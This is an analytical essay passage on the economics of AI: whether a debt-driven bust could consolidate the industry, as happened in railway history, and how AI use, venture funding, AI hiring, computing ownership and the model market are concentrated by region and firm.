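Such a bust can happen without any change in technology. Suppose two AI companies each have revenue of $12 billion a year and spend $4 billion running identical data centres. The first borrowed to build its data centres and owes lenders $5 billion a year, while the second paid for them with profits from another business. If revenue falls to $8 billion each, the first company is $1 billion short and the second still has $4 billion to spend. The second can then buy its rival's data centres cheaply and end up with the whole market. None of the cost models includes this trigger, which requires no difference in efficiency between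 the companies and no change in the trade cost, the price of computing or the coordination of agents.

*By 1873, The Railroad Boom Had Built Some Of The Largest Fortunes* (Tiarsmith, 2026) recounts one of several railway busts, which followed the failure of Jay Cooke's bank in 1873 and ruined more than a hundred railways. The article also reports a Brookings projection that spending on AI infrastructure will take a larger share of the economy than the railway boom did. Another round of railway failures in the 1890s led to reorganisations, many of them under the banker J. P. Morgan, which replaced the shares of many small railways with those of fewer large ones.

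The manufacturing mergers suggest that consolidation might come some time after the crash. The depression began in 1893, but the merger wave peaked in 1899, after share prices had recovered enough to finance the deals. The AI industry also has the features that Lamoreaux associates with price wars: high fixed costs, very rapid growth, and many new firms and customer relationships. A slump in demand could therefore set off a price war first and mergers later.

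The buyers might be utilities and infrastructure funds rather than AI companies. Nandlall (2026), in *What will an AI crash look like?*, compares the AI boom with the telecommunications bust that followed the laying of too much optical fibre in the late 1990s, and expects that a crash could let such buyers acquire assets cheaply. If these new owners rented computing to anyone who wanted it, small AI firms might find it easier to compete than they do now.

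Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns* describes other limits of the railway comparison. Track laid in the 1880s was still useful in the 1920s, and locomotives lasted 20 to 40 years. AI chips go out of date much sooner, so buying them in a crash gives a shorter advantage, though buildings and power connections last longer. Railway owners also had to serve all customers under rules that began with the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887 and became effective almost two decades later. These rules limited how much of the gain from consolidation the owners could keep. AI companies currently have no equivalent obligation.

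Merging is harder now than it was in 1899. Since 1914, American law has prohibited mergers that may substantially lessen competition. But the authorities can make an exception for a company that would otherwise fail and has no better buyer, and a crash would create many such companies at once.

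## Where AI use, money and talent are concentrated so far

Machine cognition has already become much cheaper, so if a threshold lay close to the prices of a few years ago, its effects might now be visible. AI use, investment in AI firms, computing and income can each be concentrated in different places. When a bookkeeper in Ohio asks a chatbot about a tax rule, the company that runs it may have its offices in San Francisco, its chips in Tennessee and its shareholders anywhere in the world. One of these measures can therefore become more concentrated while another spreads out.

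### Who uses AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, publishes an index that divides a place's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. A score of 1 means average use per working-age person, and Denmark scores 2.1.

In January, Anthropic (2026) reported that use was evening out quickly among US states. The Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when every state has the same use per person, fell from 0.37 in August 2025 to 0.32 in November. Anthropic projected equal use across the country in two to five years. In its model, a state's use per person, as a multiple of the average, equals the previous quarter's multiple raised to the power β. With a simple estimate of β, 0.77, a state with twice the average use would fall to 1.7 times the average after one quarter, 1.28 times after a year and 1.09 times after two years. With β at 0.99, roughly the pace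 at which important technologies spread in the twentieth century, the same state would take 17 years to fall to 1.4 times the average.

Anthropic cautioned that the projection relied on a single three-month change. Random error can also exaggerate convergence, because a state whose August figure was too high by chance will probably have a lower one in November. By February 2026 convergence had slowed, and Anthropic lengthened the projection to five to nine years. The ten states with the heaviest use per person had 38% of population-adjusted use, down from 40%. Their share would be about 20% if all states used Claude equally.

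By contrast, inequality between countries grew. It had hardly changed in the autumn, but by February the top 20 countries' share had risen from 45% to 48%. The February figures are the latest, because Anthropic's June report covers other subjects and its index page was still dated June in mid-November.

Claude is one company's product, and about a third of its chat conversations are about computing and mathematics. States with more workers in those fields use it more, which accounts for nearly two thirds of the differences between states. Microsoft's estimates of AI use in general also show that poorer countries are not catching up. An estimated 24.7% of working-age people in the richer "Global North" used AI tools in the second half of 2025, up from 22.9% six months earlier. In the "Global South", the share rose from 13.1% to 14.1%. The gap widened by almost one percentage point, but the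 ratio stayed at about 1.75.

Early users may keep an advantage for a while. Anthropic found that people who had used Claude for at least six months were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation, or 3 to 4 points after adjusting for differences such as the task. Practice may explain this, but people who got poor results may also have stopped using it. Skill from one's own practice is not an agglomeration force unless users also learn from their neighbours.

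Even perfectly equal use would say little about where firms will settle. People everywhere watch films, but few towns make them.

### The Bay Area's share of investment

The San Francisco Bay Area received about 60% of the world's AI funding in 2025 but had only 22% of the deals, according to figures from the database company Crunchbase reported in TechBriefly's *Mega deals dominate AI landscape* (2026).

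The longest series is in *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (Kyle Stanford, 2025), an analyst note for the data company PitchBook. It gives the region's share of American deals in all industries since 2015. The region's share of deal value has been far less steady, ranging from 24.1% to 56.9% a year over the past decade, according to a later note, *Differentiating VC Returns by Series Across US Regions* (Stanford, 2026).

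Other figures come from Carta, which makes software that startups use to track their shares. *Ranking the top startup ecosystems of 2025* (Dowd, 2026) covers that calendar year, and SaaStr, a site for software founders, reports Carta's update to June 2026. CryptoRank has republished a Crunchbase analysis of seed rounds, in which startups raise their first substantial sums.

| Bay Area's share of the US total | Earlier | Latest |
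|---|---|---|
| All deals, by number (Stanford) | 21.8% in 2015; below 20% only in 2021 and 2022 | 22.4% in January–September 2025 |
| All funding on Carta (Dowd, SaaStr) | 41.3% in 2025 | 41.3% in July 2025–June 2026 |
| AI funding on Carta (Dowd, SaaStr) | 53.4% in 2025 | 51.5% in July 2025–June 2026 |
| Seed funding, by value (CryptoRank) | 28% in 2023; 33% in 2024 | 45% in 2025 |
| Seed rounds, by number (CryptoRank) | About 28% in 2024 | About 33% in 2025 |

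Neither the number of deals nor Carta's figures show a sudden change, though Carta's two periods overlap by six months. Only the seed figures rise steeply. Large rounds explain part of that rise, since seed funding is less concentrated in the leading cities when Crunchbase excludes rounds of $10 million or more.

### A few very large rounds

Carta's figures miss most of the money that went to the largest AI companies. Carta's *State of Private Markets* (2026) recorded $30.4 billion of funding in the first quarter of 2026. PitchBook and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA) counted $267.2 billion for the same quarter, according to GamesBeat's *Q1 2026 hit big VC records* (2026). Five companies received $195.6 billion of that, according to PitchBook-NVCA's *Venture Monitor* (2026). The Chinese business site Huxiu's *资本即产能* (2026) names them as OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Waymo and Databricks.

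If we count all five as Bay Area companies and assume the region also received 41% of the remaining money, its share for the quarter would be 84%. Five deals can therefore double the region's share of the money even if no other startup moves.

These giant rounds do not seem to have taken money from smaller companies. Rounds under $100 million came to about $94 billion in 2024, $106 billion in 2025 and $51 billion in the first half of 2026, close to the 2025 pace. Their share of American venture funding fell from 43.8% in 2024 to 12.5% in the first half of 2026, according to the second-quarter PitchBook-NVCA report. The giant rounds can also look larger than they are. Investors had already committed $15 billion of the $65 billion that Anthropic announced in the second quarter.

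The geography of venture funding changes when the largest companies stop raising money. Bishop (2026) reports in *Rocket fuel* that American venture funding fell by 40% in the third quarter of 2026, while startups around Seattle raised a record $3.5 billion. Three of the largest Seattle deals were for Stoke Space, which makes rockets, Temporal, which makes software, and Helion, which makes fusion reactors.

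Pre-seed rounds, which come before seed funding, are a better guide because they are too small for the largest companies to distort. In the second quarter of 2026, Bay Area startups raised $1.26 billion in these rounds, 64% more than a year earlier, according to Carta's *Six ways the map of U.S. pre-seed funding shifted*. Carta's figures imply that this was about 45% of the national total. California's total rose only from $1.2 billion to $1.5 billion, so funding in the rest of the state must have fallen from roughly $430 million to $240 million. This resembles the model by Akamatsu and colleagues, in which towns lie in a circle and a growing centre takes industry from its neighbours first. But the comparison covers only two quarters, and rounding makes the size of the fall uncertain.

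Sources disagree about how geographically concentrated new AI companies are. Stanford found that more than half of first investments in new AI companies in 2025 were in the Bay Area. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, describes AI startups as becoming more evenly spread across the US by number, even though the Bay Area takes over 70% of North American AI funding.

### What keeps investors there

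Davis and Weinstein tested whether bombed cities returned to their earlier relative size, and the pandemic provided a similar test on a smaller scale. When people worked remotely, the Bay Area's share of deals fell below 20%, and investment firms in Miami and Austin raised more than in any other year of the decade. By 2025 the Bay Area's share had recovered, while Miami's firms raised their lowest total since 2018. The recovery is consistent with a strong agglomeration force, but the disturbance was too small to show whether a different pattern could also have lasted.

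Stanford's data suggest how that force works. About 66% of Bay Area startups raise a second round, compared with 60% nationally. Investors in the large hubs may also ask companies to move their headquarters closer, which brings more startups to the places with the most money.

Investors have to pay more for shares in Bay Area companies, which discourages concentration there much as high rents do. The median valuation of a startup at its seed round was 26% higher there than in the rest of the country in 2015, and 34.5% higher in 2025. So far this premium has not cancelled out the region's advantage, since seed investments there have returned 31.2% a year since 2009, more than in any other region except New York, at 39.6%.

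In December, Robbins (2026) reported in *As AI swallows San Francisco, emerging VCs find refuge* that new investment managers had closed more funds in New York than in the Bay Area for the first time in 20 years. If newcomers are leaving because the Bay Area has become too crowded, its share of deals might eventually level off. But established managers have most of the money, and Bay Area firms received 55% of what investors committed to American venture funds in 2025.

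### Who hires AI workers

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, traced workers' moves between listed companies in the United States, Europe and Southeast Asia from 2010 to 2022. They counted a worker as AI talent if the job they left had an AI-related term in its title or description. The top tenth of recruiting firms took 55.8% of these workers in 2010 and 73.0% in 2022. For other workers, the share stayed near 83%.

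AI hiring has become more concentrated but is still less concentrated than hiring in general. Part of the increase is probably due to growth in the number of AI workers. When there are few of them, many firms recruit only one or two a year, so the top recruiters can't be far ahead.

Li and colleagues also tested whether past hiring attracts more workers. In their model, a firm's chance of making the next hire is proportional to k^α, where k is the number of people it has already hired. In network theory, once α exceeds 1, this kind of model eventually links one member to almost all the others. The estimates of α for AI workers are 1.046 in the United States, 1.035 in Europe and 1.239 in Southeast Asia. For other workers, all three are slightly below 1. An American firm with ten times as many past AI hires as a rival would attract about 11 times as many new ones, compared with about nine times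 for other workers.

The American and European estimates put AI hiring barely above the threshold of 1, which is weak evidence that one firm will take over. Better pay or prospects could also explain the pattern, since they would attract more people to a company every year even if its past hires made no difference.

The leading firms also change often. Typically, 72.6% of the American firms in the most central tenth of the AI hiring network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network for other workers. In Southeast Asia, where α is highest, only 32% stayed in the top tenth of the AI network. This suggests that early success does not lock in the winners, since lock-in should make leaders most secure where α is highest.

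The data end before the boom in generative AI and leave out unlisted companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, but they suggest that investors value a central position. A firm whose centrality rises by one standard deviation is worth about 2.3% more the following year, adjusting for its size and workforce. The link to earnings is weaker.

### Chips and profits

In a 2025 study of about 500 AI supercomputers, Konstantin Pilz and colleagues found that the United States had about 75% of the computing power and China about 15%. Companies owned 80% of it, up from 40% in 2019, and governments and universities owned most of the rest. The study covered only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing, so these shares are rough.

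Within the United States, AI computing systems are often far from the offices of the firms that control them. The largest system in the study was xAI's Colossus in Memphis, Tennessee, about 1,800 miles from the company's offices in Palo Alto. A data centre needs cheap land and a lot of electricity, but few staff and no nearby customers, so hosting one is weak evidence that a region is becoming a centre of the AI industry.

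Ownership matters more for economic power, and few companies can afford to compete on the scale of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Li and colleagues cite its plan to spend $175–185 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than half of all American venture funding in 2025. Companies that own computing capacity are also buying stakes in the firms that rent it. According to Huxiu, the chip maker Nvidia invested more than $40 billion in AI companies in the first four months of 2026, and cloud companies have used investments to secure long contracts with AI developers.

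There is little direct evidence on where the income ends up, but investors' valuations of private companies offer a clue. PitchBook-NVCA list 15 leading American private companies, and the ten in the Bay Area account for 94% of the total value. Without OpenAI and Anthropic, the region's share is 78%. *Unicorn Market Cap 2026* (Gil, 2026), an investor's blog post on "unicorns" (private companies worth at least $1 billion), puts the Bay Area's share at 63% for those from 2023–2025 and 33% for older ones.

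These figures count expected income where companies are headquartered, but much of the actual income will go to shareholders elsewhere, including pension funds and universities that invest through Bay Area firms. Losses may also fall outside the places that use AI most. In Anthropic's survey of about 9,700 users, the share of their tasks that people thought AI could do was about 10 percentage points lower in rich countries than in other countries. The survey isn't representative, since it covers only fairly regular Claude users.

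### The market for models

A few companies sell most of the AI models that businesses use. In December 2025, the investment firm Menlo Ventures estimated that Anthropic received 40% of business spending on access to language models, OpenAI 27% and Google 21%. Menlo has invested in Anthropic, so it has an interest in that ranking. Those three shares alone give a Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (the sum of squared market shares) of 2,770, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market.

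In 2023, by the same firm's estimates, OpenAI had 50%, Anthropic 12% and Google 7%, which gives an index of at least 2,693. The index barely changed after that, even though OpenAI lost almost half its share and Anthropic more than tripled its own. Valuations have also changed quickly. Anthropic's valuation before new money rose from $350 billion to $900 billion in three months of 2026, passing OpenAI's.

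Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, also limit what the leaders can charge. The best of them are mostly Chinese and some months behind the best closed models. Roodman and Bye's estimate of how fast prices fall for a newly reached level of performance implies that a customer who waits three months pays about a third as much for it.

But cheap alternatives do not automatically win customers. Menlo estimated that open-weight models' share of business use fell from 19% to 11% during 2025. Zhu's price index did not fall in the first half of 2026. This could also be an early sign of market power, but a shortage of chips would keep prices from falling as well.

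### What a crossed threshold would look like

If activity had tipped towards one region, the shift should appear first among the newest firms, because established firms are slow to move. In Arthur's model, once a town's lead is large enough, every new firm chooses it. The Bay Area's share of seed rounds rose by about 5 percentage points in 2025, but two thirds of rounds still went to firms elsewhere. A rise in that share to 50% and then 70%, especially after AI prices had stopped falling, would be much stronger evidence of a threshold.

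A boom in a region's speciality can also raise its share of total funding without a tipping point. Suppose the Bay Area always receives 52% of AI funding and 25% of other funding. If AI grows from 40% to 65% of all funding, the region's overall share rises from about 36% to 43%. If the region had passed a tipping point, its share of AI funding would be rising, but Carta's figures show a slight fall.

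The market for models and the network of AI hiring have both changed leaders. If the advantage of scale grew without limit, the leader should pull further ahead each year, so these changes are evidence against lock-in among AI developers. But the coordination threshold concerns firms in any industry that run large numbers of agents. Testing for that threshold would require the firm-size statistics that Imas and colleagues propose.

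The geographic argument also concerns other industries, such as bookkeeping, law and advertising. AI developers in San Francisco won't necessarily attract bookkeepers, just as Detroit's car makers didn't attract the country's taxi firms. If AI let bookkeeping firms locate anywhere, the effect would show up in regional trade and employment in bookkeeping, not in figures on Claude use, venture funding or data centres.
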